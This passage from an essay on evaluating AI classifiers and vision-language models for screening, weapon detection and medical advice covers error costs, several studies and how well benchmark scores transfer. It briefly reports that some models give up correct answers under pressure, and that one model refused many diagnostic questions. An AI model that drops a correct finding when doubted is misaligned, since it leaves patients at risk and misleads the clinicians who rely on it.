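That is as good as finding about 350 cancers among 100,000 women without a single false alarm.

The natural baselines for the classifier are flagging nobody, which always has a net benefit of 0, and flagging everybody. The next table shows net benefit in hits per 100,000 women, with the classifier's sensitivity fixed at 90% and its specificity at 95%.

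| A miss costs as much as | Matching threshold | Classifier | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | −4,525 | −99,000 |
| 9 false alarms | 10% | −103 | −10,556 |
| 50 false alarms | 2% | 351 | −1,490 |
| 200 false alarms | 0.5% | 425 | 3 |
| 2,000 false alarms | 0.05% | 448 | 450 |

The classifier is better than flagging nobody or flagging everybody when a miss is between about 11 and 1,890 times as bad as a false alarm. The lower limit is about 11 because the classifier raises 4,975 false alarms for 450 hits. In the row where a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, it does more harm than good, but with the high threshold from the earlier table, its net benefit is 350 − 995/9, or about 239.

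A perfect classifier would score 500 here, or 0.005 per woman. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls it unintuitive that a perfect score is not 1 and that the maximum depends on how common the condition is. A clinic with ten times as many cancers per woman can therefore report a much higher net benefit with the same classifier, so net benefit transfers between clinics no better than accuracy does.

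### When people disagree about the costs

One objection to weighting errors differently is that nobody knows how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. Patients differ in how much they fear surgery, and the harm a flag does depends on the treatment that follows. False alarms and misses also often harm different people. Any particular ratio therefore looks arbitrary, and accuracy may seem more neutral because it can be calculated without choosing one.

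But accuracy also assumes a ratio, namely 1, and hardly anyone would defend that for cancer screening. A better reply is to report results for a range of ratios, as the table does crudely. Decision curve analysis plots net benefit against the threshold, with separate lines for using the model, flagging everybody and flagging nobody. Readers find their own threshold on the horizontal axis. If one doctor thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 20 needless follow-ups and another thinks 500, they can both accept the screening classifier without settling their disagreement, since both figures lie between 11 and 1,890. A doctor who thinks 5 should reject it at its present threshold, and the dispute would then be about how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless follow-up.

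Flores and colleagues propose averaging cost over the range of thresholds that experts consider plausible, such as 5% to 20%. The widely used Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, amounts to an average over every possible threshold, including ones that no clinician would choose. Averaging net benefit itself would be a mistake because its values at different thresholds can be added up only under special assumptions, as Millard and colleagues show.

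A range does not help if the model would be useful at one end and harmful at the other. All these calculations also give the thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first, though later ones can do more harm or less. A clinic with room for only 1,000 follow-ups cannot examine 5,425 women, so in practice its capacity determines the threshold, and staff who have seen a hundred false alarms in a row may pay less attention to the next alert.

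### A false alarm at a school

On October 20, 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI system flagged his empty bag of chips as a possible gun (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). Four students later sued, alleging that eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed all four (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

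The system, made by Omnilert, searches pictures from more than 7,000 school cameras for objects that look like firearms. Guns are far rarer in these pictures than cancers are in mammograms. If software with the screening classifier's specificity judged one picture per camera per minute for ten hours a day, it would judge 4.2 million pictures and raise about 210,000 false alarms every day. To raise only one a day, it would need a specificity of about 99.99998%.

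The specificity of Omnilert's software is evidently far above 95%, since the district's staff received thousands of alerts over about two years, not hundreds of thousands a day. Even so, few alerts required the police, according to an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education that Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?*. Omnilert's own monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. This means that fewer than 4 in every 10,000 initial flags required a police call.

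Not all the other alerts were mistakes, because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also do not measure sensitivity, because a gun that the software misses usually leaves no record. A student injured in a shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's pistol before he fired. No court has ruled on the allegation.

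According to the Maryland lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that the student had a gun. If its scores were calibrated, nine out of ten alerts with that score would involve a gun. That is hard to reconcile with the district's record, although other alerts may have had lower scores.

People were supposed to catch such errors. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the alert first and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal, who received alerts only for information, reported the alert to the school's police officer. It was after hours, so the officer called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23.

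The reviewers got the right answer within two minutes, but it did not reach the principal. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation. Fifteen people had received the notification, and the inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the inspector general's warning that the district loses control over notifications once the police are involved.

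Human review changes the cost side of the threshold rule. If it works, a false alarm costs a few seconds of someone's attention. Set against a shooting, that is almost nothing, and a very low threshold makes sense. The full cost of a false alarm, however, is

$$\text{cost of a look} + r \times \text{cost of an armed response},$$

where $r$ is the share of false alarms that reach the police despite the review. If an armed response is as bad as 10,000 looks and one false alarm in 1,000 gets through, the average false alarm costs 11 looks instead of 1. The sensible threshold therefore depends on text messages and phone screens as well as on the software, and a test of the software alone cannot supply $r$.

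Officials and the company said afterwards that the technology had worked as intended, according to The Banner. That is defensible for a detector that errs on the side of caution and leaves the decision to people, but it does not lessen the harm of this false alarm. The student's grandfather said a month later that the boy was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had stopped him. The students now want a court to bar the district from using the system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and passing on cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, which the students' lawyers maintain.

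### Grading errors by harm

Misses can also differ in how much harm they do. Missing a small, slow-growing tumour that a radiologist will find at the next screening is less harmful than missing one that is about to spread, but each counts as one miss. Evaluators can get more detail by grading every error separately.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) weights errors in medical advice by their potential harm. The latest version, from 2026, uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, along with ten variants of each case. Three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug, from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error, and so is recommending one rated 3 or less. The further the rating is from the middle of the scale, the worse the potential harm. A severe error has a weight of 24, a moderate one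 8 and a mild one 1. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians classed it that way.

These weights can change a score substantially. Suppose a patient needs an urgent test, whose omission could do severe harm, and two pieces of routine advice, whose omission could do mild harm. A plan that includes any two of the three scores 67% if every item counts equally. With the weights, a plan that omits one piece of advice scores 25/26, or 96%, and a plan that omits the test scores 2/26, or 8%.

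The study tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before they answer. Following the worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases, even though such models do well on tests of medical knowledge. Some severe errors were bad advice. For instance, after a cancer patient had reacted dangerously to an infusion, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with the next one under precautions, while GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it. But more than 80% were omissions, which are harder for a reader to notice because an incomplete plan can look as competent as a complete one.

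The 24.6% is a rate of potential harm under strict marking, not a forecast of injuries. A language model did the marking, and its marks matched physicians' about as well as physicians' marks matched each other's, but it often marked an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well add unprompted. Advising nothing scored worse than every language model, so a patient with no access to a specialist could still be better off with the advice.

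The researchers chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of the systems stayed stable around those values. They did not base the weights on evidence from patients or outcome data that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The weights are suitable for comparing systems, but a hospital deciding whether to use one at all still has to judge for itself how bad each kind of error is.

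In a second part of the study, 101 physicians wrote plans with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them. Human reviewers can therefore omit correct output as well as stop errors.

### How much an average limits the worst errors

Premise 2 of the transfer argument is that a high average leaves few harmful errors. The screening programme is a counterexample. The classifier's 95.0% accuracy there means 5,025 errors among 100,000 women, of which 50 are missed cancers and 4,975 are false alarms. A useless classifier that flagged 4,525 healthy women and none of the 500 with cancer would also make 5,025 errors, and so have the same accuracy.

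An average can support the premise if it is high enough. At an accuracy of 99.99% the programme would see ten errors, and even if all ten were misses, the classifier would still find 490 of the 500 cancers. In general, sensitivity is at least

$$1 - \frac{1 - \text{accuracy}}{\pi},$$

which guarantees something only if the error rate is lower than the prevalence. For a condition that affects half the cases, an accuracy of 95% guarantees a sensitivity of at least 90%. For one that affects one case in 200, it guarantees nothing, and for guns in school corridors no realistic accuracy would.

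The scores for everyday descriptions come even less close to such a guarantee. They average how similar the descriptions are to human sentences, so they don't determine the number of errors, and mistaking a lamp for a gun hardly lowers them. Premise 2 is reasonable where mistakes are about equally harmful and easy to correct, as in a photo album. For screening and weapon detection, the developer has to count misses and false alarms separately at the threshold that will be used, which takes a great many cases because positive cases are rare.

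## The same models tested on describing and on deciding

The third premise of the transfer argument is that a model good at describing is also good at classifying. Researchers can check this by giving the same models both kinds of task, ideally on the same images, and having people do them too.

### Dense breasts and biopsies

In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, Abbasian Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) asked four models and three radiologists the same questions about each of 215 breasts, using existing mammograms from 179 women. The models were ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and Muse Spark, the latest versions in early 2026. The questions included whether the breast was dense and whether it needed a biopsy. Dense breasts have a lot of glandular and fibrous tissue, which can hide a tumour.

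Density describes the general look of the tissue. The biopsy task requires a decision, and a wrong answer means a missed cancer or a needless procedure. The table shows accuracy on standard mammograms. The models did each task twice, once with the plain images and once with the lesion (the suspicious area) outlined by hand.

| Question | Answering "yes" every time | Four models | Three radiologists |
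|---|---|---|---|
| Is the breast dense? | 63% | 62–72% | 56–79% |
| Does it need a biopsy? | 61% | 61–75% | 85–90% |

The models scored within the radiologists' range on density but well below it on biopsy. This was because the radiologists did much better on biopsy than on density, while the models' scores hardly changed. Balanced accuracy shows the same pattern. The models scored 50–71% on density and 51–70% on biopsy, while the radiologists scored 58–76% and 84–91%.

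A model can therefore match people on a task because people do badly at it. Radiologists have long disagreed about density, and one of the three radiologists scored 56%, lower than if they had called every breast dense. This is a problem for the transfer argument because it starts from a comparison with people. A hospital that saw only the density results might conclude that these models read mammograms about as well as radiologists do, but the models were 10 to 28 points worse on biopsies.

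The density scores would not have helped the hospital choose between the models either. On the plain images, ranking the four models by accuracy on density gave exactly the reverse of their ranking on biopsy. The two rankings were fairly similar by balanced accuracy, however, so four models are too few to show whether density scores can guide the choice. Answering that requires correlations across many benchmarks.

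This comparison only approximates a test of describing against deciding. The models chose from fixed answers to the density question instead of writing free descriptions. A wrong density label can also do harm, because density affects whether a woman is offered an extra ultrasound or MRI scan.

The choice of reference standard matters more. Two other radiologists had graded each breast on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as needing a biopsy. The biopsy score so defined measures agreement with radiologists, which is probably easier for other radiologists. The reference standard for malignancy was a tissue examination or long-term follow-up. One of the three radiologists agreed with the reference on 85% of the biopsy decisions but was right about malignancy in only 64% of the breasts.

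The models came much closer to the radiologists on malignancy. With the outlines, they classified 73–79% of the breasts correctly, compared with 64–83% for the radiologists. The two best models, Sonnet 4.6 and Muse Spark, had areas under the ROC curve of 0.87 and 0.83, and the radiologists' areas ranged from 0.81 to 0.88. None of these differences was statistically significant. Without the outlines, the models' accuracy fell to 65–72%. The radiologists had no outlines to show them where the lesions were, and finding lesions is a large part of screening.

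Readers with similar areas under the curve can still make very different errors. With outlines, Sonnet 4.6 called only 2 of the 131 malignant breasts benign, while the radiologists missed 26, 32 and 72. But it called 47 of the 84 benign breasts malignant, compared with 6 to 11 for the radiologists. Suppose the model kept these error rates in the earlier screening example, where 0.5% of 100,000 women have cancer. It would miss about 8 cancers and raise about 55,700 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, using the model would be worse than flagging nobody. A higher threshold would help, but someone would have to choose it using cases from a screening programme, since 61% of the breasts in this study had cancer.

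The gap narrowed on images taken with a contrast agent, which makes many tumours stand out. The models' accuracy on biopsy rose to 69–83% and the radiologists' to 87–92%. When given outlines, Muse Spark no longer differed significantly from the weakest radiologist. However, the images come from a public collection, so some may have been in the models' training data.

### Diagnosing from the description alone

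A model might fail a yes-or-no question even though it has picked up the relevant signs in the image. Its description might then mention those signs, and a better reader could use it to answer the question. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, tested this idea on four small open models: the general models LLaVA and Gemma, and their medically trained counterparts, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma.

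The models had to detect brain tumours in MRI scans, pneumonia in chest X-rays, melanoma in close-up photographs of skin, and invasive breast cancer in tissue samples. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without, so guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers first asked about each image directly, in six wordings, and the results depended heavily on the wording. MedGemma was right about 56% of the X-rays when the options were "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia" and about 75% when they came in the opposite order. Gemma refused to answer for 84 of the 100 X-rays when the question was "Does this image contain pneumonia?", but for at most 6 when it was given two options.

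LLaVA-Med had the worst result, although its score looked stable at exactly 50% with every wording. Its other scores imply that it answered "no pneumonia" for all 100 X-rays in both multiple-choice versions and called all 100 diseased or abnormal in the other four.

For the second test, each model described the image in great detail for a physician, and in some runs the prompt named the disease in question. GPT-5.1 then answered yes or no from the description alone. The table shows the average share of correct answers for MedGemma, the most accurate of the four models. The direct questions in the table are those that asked for a one-word answer.

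| Task | MedGemma asked directly | GPT-5.1 reading MedGemma's description |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 79% | 82% |
| Pneumonia | 70% | 70% |
| Skin cancer | 58% | 55% |
| Breast cancer in tissue | 51% | 51% |

A much stronger reader got almost nothing more out of the descriptions than MedGemma had already given in its answers. McLaughlin and colleagues do report larger gains for Gemma on a different measure, the F1 score:

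$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}.$$

On a 100-point scale, Gemma's F1 rose from 54 to 65 on pneumonia and from 42 to 65 on skin cancer. But answering "yes" to all 100 descriptions would score 67. Gemma had also refused 24% of the direct questions about pneumonia and 37% of those about skin cancer, whereas GPT-5.1 always answered. Each refusal counted as an error. The descriptions therefore made up for refusals, but there is little sign that they contained diagnoses the direct answers missed.

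The method also doesn't show where a failure arises. A description contains only what the model put into words, so the signs of breast cancer may have been lost in the visual encoder or later. The researchers therefore checked whether the encoders' outputs for healthy and diseased images formed separate clusters. On a scale where 1 means clearly separate and 0 means overlapping, brain scans averaged 0.10 and chest X-rays 0.026. These low values suggest that the encoders captured little of the difference, although outputs can differ consistently without forming clusters.

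These models have 4 to 7 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Their failures are weak evidence about what the largest models can do, but they show that a detailed description of a medical image can be no more useful to a diagnostician than random guessing.

### When someone acts on the description

A blind person who photographs a can to find out what is in it will act on the description. The description has to identify the product, so in this case a description task also serves as a classification task.

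Garg and colleagues counted a description as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, such as "light red" for kidney beans. They used 1,859 photographs taken by blind people, all of products that sighted people could identify despite any flaws in the image. The table shows the share of correct descriptions for each type of flaw.

| Flaw | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
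|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Blur | 143 | 78% | 79% | 50% | 52% |
| Bad framing | 250 | 84% | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| Rotation | 55 | 89% | 87% | 71% | 35% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 64% | 65% | 27% | 16% |

Llama and Molmo scored almost the same on the clean photographs, but Llama was right twice as often as Molmo on rotated ones. The clean scores alone would have given no reason to prefer either model. Of the flawed photographs, 59% had more than one flaw.

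Some of the wrong descriptions were detailed and fluent. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup, and its description included a brand name and a picture of strawberries on the label. When a photograph of a pack of Sprite Zero cut off the brand name, GPT-4.1 called the drink Dr Pepper and the other three models called it Pepsi.

Descriptions that only left out the variety were marked wrong, so the error rates include many harmless omissions. But one survey respondent, whose husband is severely allergic to peaches, was told that a can of pears was a can of peaches. More than 45% of respondents said they would mostly rely on AI to read a medication label, and over half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

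An accurate description can also fail to support a decision. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, give the example of a car parked on the right side of the street. A sighted reader may find that description informative, but a blind pedestrian needs to know how to avoid walking into the car. The six blind and low-vision people in their pilot study wanted directions, and distances in metres or steps, rather than general warnings to watch out for cars.

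### How much depends on training

Vision-language models have also had trouble classifying ordinary photographs. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell et al., 2024) compared ten of them with CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the list of classes in its prompt, GPT-4 classified 60.6% of the photographs correctly, while the best CLIP model reached 79.2%.

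The gap was especially puzzling for LLaVA-1.5 because it uses a version of CLIP as its visual encoder. That encoder scored 74.8% on its own, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 22.8% when it had to name the object without a list. Other ways of extracting an answer raised its score only to 47.6%.

Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers in the last layer of LLaVA-1.5 to find out where the information went. It classified 77.1% of the photographs correctly, so the information about the class was still present in the last layer but didn't reach the model's answer.

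The main cause was the training data. LLaVA-1.5 recognized 82.7% of the photographs from classes that appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but only 3.0% of those from classes that appeared fewer than ten times. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet's training photographs raised its accuracy to 85.7%, about the same as CLIP's after similar training.

Another of their experiments supports the third premise. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on captions that mentioned the class, such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass", instead of on questions about the class. On 102 kinds of flower, its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 92.0%, compared with 97.6% after training on the questions. On 196 kinds of car, it rose from 0.0% to 85.4%, compared with 90.4%. Training on descriptions worked nearly as well as training on classification questions, provided that the descriptions named the class.

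That condition is hard to meet in safety-critical tasks. Web captions often name dogs and buses, but presumably few name the type of lesion in a mammogram. A test on everyday scenes also consists mostly of common objects, for which training data are plentiful.

The fine-tuning worked because the training photographs belonged to the same classes as the test photographs. Broader medical training had mixed effects in the study by McLaughlin and colleagues. With one-word answers, MedGemma was right on 79% of the brain scans and Gemma on 60%, but LLaVA-Med was right on 58% and LLaVA on 69%. Training for one task can also make a model less accurate on another. After fine-tuning on ImageNet alone, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions that required knowledge about the objects in the photographs fell from 38.0% to 30.6%. Accuracy rose to 49.8% when the researchers mixed the model's original training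 data back in.

### How much depends on the test

Some of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found may have come from their marking. They counted an answer as right only if it contained the name of the class, so "laptop" would have been wrong for a photograph labelled "notebook computer". In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues examined how much such choices matter. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the same 625 ImageNet photographs with different sets of options.

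| Options | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| The right class and three random ones | 99.6% |
| The right class and three that are easy to confuse with it | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 classes | 74.7% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures as the model's accuracy on ImageNet. The first is the least relevant to a safety-critical use, where the alternatives tend to resemble each other. A radiologist, for example, has to tell a malignant lesion from a benign one that looks much like it, rather than from an unrelated object.

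Offering only two options also makes models look closer in accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues cut the number of classes from 100 to 2, CLIP's lead over LLaVA-1.5 shrank from 46 percentage points to 6. But LLaVA-1.5 made about 24 times as many errors as CLIP with 2 classes, up from about 7 times with 100. If each error could injure someone, the ratio of errors would matter more than the gap in accuracy.

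Kisel and colleagues also compared naming the object freely with choosing from the full list, on 31,250 photographs. They used embeddings to match each free answer to the class closest in meaning. GPT-4o scored 70.9% with free answers and 75.4% with the list, and InternVL3.5 also did better with the list. Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision did better with free answers. The difference was about five points for every model except LLaVA-OneVision, which scored 62.0% with free answers and 43.4% with the list. More than a quarter of its answers to the list question were not on the list. When the researchers matched those to the closest class too, its list score rose to 52.7%.

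Wrong labels distorted the comparison further. The researchers relabelled all 31,250 photographs and found that for about one in ten, the original label was not among the correct ones. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while the best specialized classifier stayed at about 90%, so the gap narrowed from about 14 points to 8. The specialized classifier was trained on ImageNet's labels, so it may have learned some of their quirks. The relabelling may also have favoured the models a little, because the annotators saw a list of model predictions for each photograph.

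### Distinctions that a description can skip

These experiments give no evidence of a fixed limit on how well vision-language models can classify. Better marking and more training examples both reduced the gap. For objects that people ordinarily name, describing and classifying may well draw on much the same ability, since most models scored similarly with and without a list.

However, training does not change what each task requires. "A can of fruit" is an adequate description of both canned pears and canned peaches, but a classifier that has to protect someone with a peach allergy must tell them apart. A description test shows whether a model can do this only if the test requires it, as the product study did. Everyday captions cannot distinguish many benign lesions from malignant ones, because an untrained person cannot see the difference.

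Classifying also requires a threshold for settling doubtful cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a biopsy for 123 of the 215 breasts when it had the plain images, and for 214 when it had the outlines. Its accuracy fell only from 69% to 61%, but a clinic using the model with the outlines would have sent almost every woman for a biopsy. Descriptions have no threshold, so a description score could not have shown this problem.

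Fine-tuning could probably correct much of this behaviour, but it produces a different model, so the old description score no longer applies. Fine-tuning would also require many mammograms with known outcomes. The developer could set some of these aside as a test and measure the model's errors on them directly, instead of inferring them from its descriptions.

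## Whether scores on one task predict scores on another

The study of dense breasts and biopsies compared only four models. Larger studies compare dozens or thousands, and most find that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This is the best evidence for the third premise of the transfer argument. If most visual tasks depend on one general ability, a model's description score partly measures that ability and so indirectly predicts how well the model will classify.

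These studies report correlations. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises. A rank correlation uses the models' ranks instead of their scores, so it is 1 whenever both tests put the models in the same order.

### One component behind many scores

Principal component analysis summarizes each model's scores on many benchmarks as closely as possible in a single number. It first rescales every benchmark to the same mean and spread, so that a hard test counts as much as an easy one. It then finds the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that differs most between models. This sum varies widely if the same models do well on every benchmark, but much less if each model is good at something different, because its high and low scores largely cancel out.

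The result is the first principal component, and its importance is the share of all the variation in scores that it accounts for. For $K$ benchmarks with the same correlation $r$ between every pair, and $r$ not negative, that share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give 1/12, or 8%, and twelve perfectly correlated ones 100%.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores of 96 configurations of frontier language models on the same twelve benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge, coding and professional work. Each configuration was one model at one reasoning setting. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. If every pair of benchmarks had correlated at exactly that level, the first component would have accounted for 81%, so the 79.4% figure mostly restates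 how strongly the benchmarks correlate.

The transfer argument depends instead on predicting a model's score on a test it has not taken. Zhu also examined this, by withholding each of four benchmarks of professional work in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven scores explained 77% of the variation in the withheld one. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, so if models' scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 10 points, the prediction would typically be off by about 5.

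Two tests of whether the professional benchmarks measure anything distinct gave different results. In the structural test, these benchmarks did not have enough in common with one another, beyond what they shared with the rest, to need a component of their own. In the predictive test, three components predicted a withheld benchmark better than the simple average did, reducing the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43, although the advantage reversed with another family of statistical methods that fitted the data less well. Smaller differences between models may therefore matter for prediction even when the first component is dominant. The 79% is a structural result, so it is not direct evidence of transfer, which is a claim about prediction.

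Zhu's main analysis also contained no image benchmark, because too few of the models had a score on the only candidate.

### General scores and physical-world tests

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) address the question more directly in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*. They collected the scores of 51 models on twelve visual tests for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The tests include judging depth, counting objects and pointing to a free space. The first component accounted for 55% of the variation in scores.

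A separate first component summarizes nine general benchmarks, such as exam questions, document reading and video understanding. Across the 32 models with enough data, it had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the physical-world component. Even MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam, had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the physical-world component, though only 16 models had MMLU-Pro scores. These results suggest that a model with a high description score would tend to do well on other visual tasks too.

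However, the 0.95 describes a summary of twelve tests, which averages out much of what is peculiar to each. Single tests were harder to predict: a statistical model using scores on the other eleven could explain 73% of the variation on the most predictable test but only 32% on the least predictable. Two of the tests, one on spatial reasoning in video and one on perception across several images, had a rank correlation of 0.002. Looking for tumours is more like a single test than like the average of twelve. Navasardyan and Davtyan point out that a low figure can also mean that a test is noisy. None of their tests measured whether a robot completed a real task.

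Some properties that matter in use seem to have little to do with accuracy. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) tested 42 small vision-language models on several abilities, including whether they kept a correct answer under pressure to change it. That ability had a correlation of at most 0.26 with any of the others. If a model detects a cancer but withdraws the finding when a radiologist doubts it, the cancer could be missed.

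### Placing benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took the idea of one general ability furthest. They gave each of 179 models a capability $C$, and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The predicted score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}},$$

which is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this explained 81% of the variation on average. That is impressive for one number per model, although Ho and colleagues had used the same scores to fit the formula. They acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. On GeoBench, a benchmark with images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse.

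Suppose the formula were exactly right and a model had a capability of 2. It would score 95% on a description test with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 3, but 50% on a classification test with a difficulty of 2 and the same slope. The same general ability can therefore produce very different scores. The description score can't be used to estimate how difficult the classification test is, so someone has to give that test to some models first.

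### Successive generations of models

Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything. Two benchmarks will therefore correlate even if success on one does not predict success on the other among models released in the same month. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained about half of the variation in the main factor.

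Krakauer's figures suggest that models may have become more specialized. On four text benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but a larger comparison also suggests specialization. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 100 vision-language models on the separate skills in one benchmark. Most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6 among the bottom 50 models, but the correlations were noticeably lower among the top 50.

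A hospital would normally choose between good, recent models, so the correlation among those is the relevant one. Even if the underlying relation stays the same, a correlation is weaker in a group of similar models. If the candidates' description scores have a spread of only $u$ times the spread in the full group, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}},$$

provided that the relation is linear and the scatter around it is constant. A correlation of 0.95 falls to about 0.6 when the candidates' spread is a quarter of the original.

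Testing more models does not solve this problem if many of them are versions of the same model. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, many of them modified versions of a few base models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fit the results better than a general factor alone. Gains on one benchmark sometimes came with losses on another.

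### From everyday photographs to X-rays

For the previous generation of image classifiers, whether scores on one task predicted scores on another depended on where the images came from. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) compared 16 network architectures (network designs) on ImageNet and 12 other image collections. The rank correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and on the other collections was 0.99 when the researchers kept the ImageNet-trained network fixed and trained only a final classifier, and 0.97 when they fine-tuned the whole network.

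Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021), in *CheXtransfer*, tested whether ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on chest X-rays. They trained 16 architectures on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays, and measured the area under the ROC curve for five findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and for the label "no finding". The rank correlation between this measure and ImageNet accuracy was 0.06 for networks that had first trained on ImageNet and 0.08 for networks that had not. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

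Sixteen architectures are too few to rule out a relation. A correlation of 0.06 in a sample that small is compatible with true values from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, though not with values near 0.97. The pretrained networks also had nearly equal areas, from 0.853 to 0.866. The uncertainty about each area was as large as that range, so any ranking of the networks was partly noise. The networks without pretraining varied more, from 0.814 to 0.866, and still showed no relation.

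Pretraining on ImageNet's everyday photographs raised the area under the curve for X-rays by about 0.016 on average. Training on photographs can therefore help networks read X-rays, even when their scores on photographs do not show which network will read X-rays best.

*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) found a similar pattern in six image datasets that did not come from the web, after fine-tuning 19 architectures on each. Accuracy on these datasets generally rose with ImageNet accuracy over the full range, but much less among architectures that scored above 70% on ImageNet. In that group, the correlation was 0.44 for melanoma and 0.06 for diabetic eye disease. Even for melanoma, a gain of ten points on ImageNet was associated with a gain of only half a point in the area under the curve, on a scale of 100. Varying the colours and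 angles of the training images more raised the eye-disease scores further, so those scores had not reached a ceiling.

Fang and colleagues noted that all 12 collections in the 2018 study came from the web, as ImageNet does. A correlation among them is good evidence about other web photographs but weaker evidence about hospital scans. These experiments are less informative about current vision-language models, which people often use on medical images without further training.

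### The same task on new images

Transfer is easier when the classes stay the same and only the images change. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 classifiers and tested each on images like its training images and on images from a different source. When plotted against each other, the two accuracies often lay almost exactly on a line. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and on a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.6% of the variation.

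The line is straight only after a transformation called the probit, which converts each accuracy into a position on the standard bell curve. An accuracy of 95% becomes 1.64, because 95% of the area under the curve lies below that value. Models usually do worse on the new images, so the line runs below the one that would mark equal accuracy. In one of the researchers' simulations, the line passes through zero and has a slope of 0.7.

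| Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on new images | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 2.5 times |
| 99% | 94.8% | 5.2 times |

The models keep the same ranking, and their accuracy on the new images is perfectly predictable from their accuracy on the familiar ones, but the model that scores 99% on the familiar images makes about five times as many errors on the new ones. To predict this, a developer needs the slope of the line relating the two accuracies, which comes from testing models on the new images.

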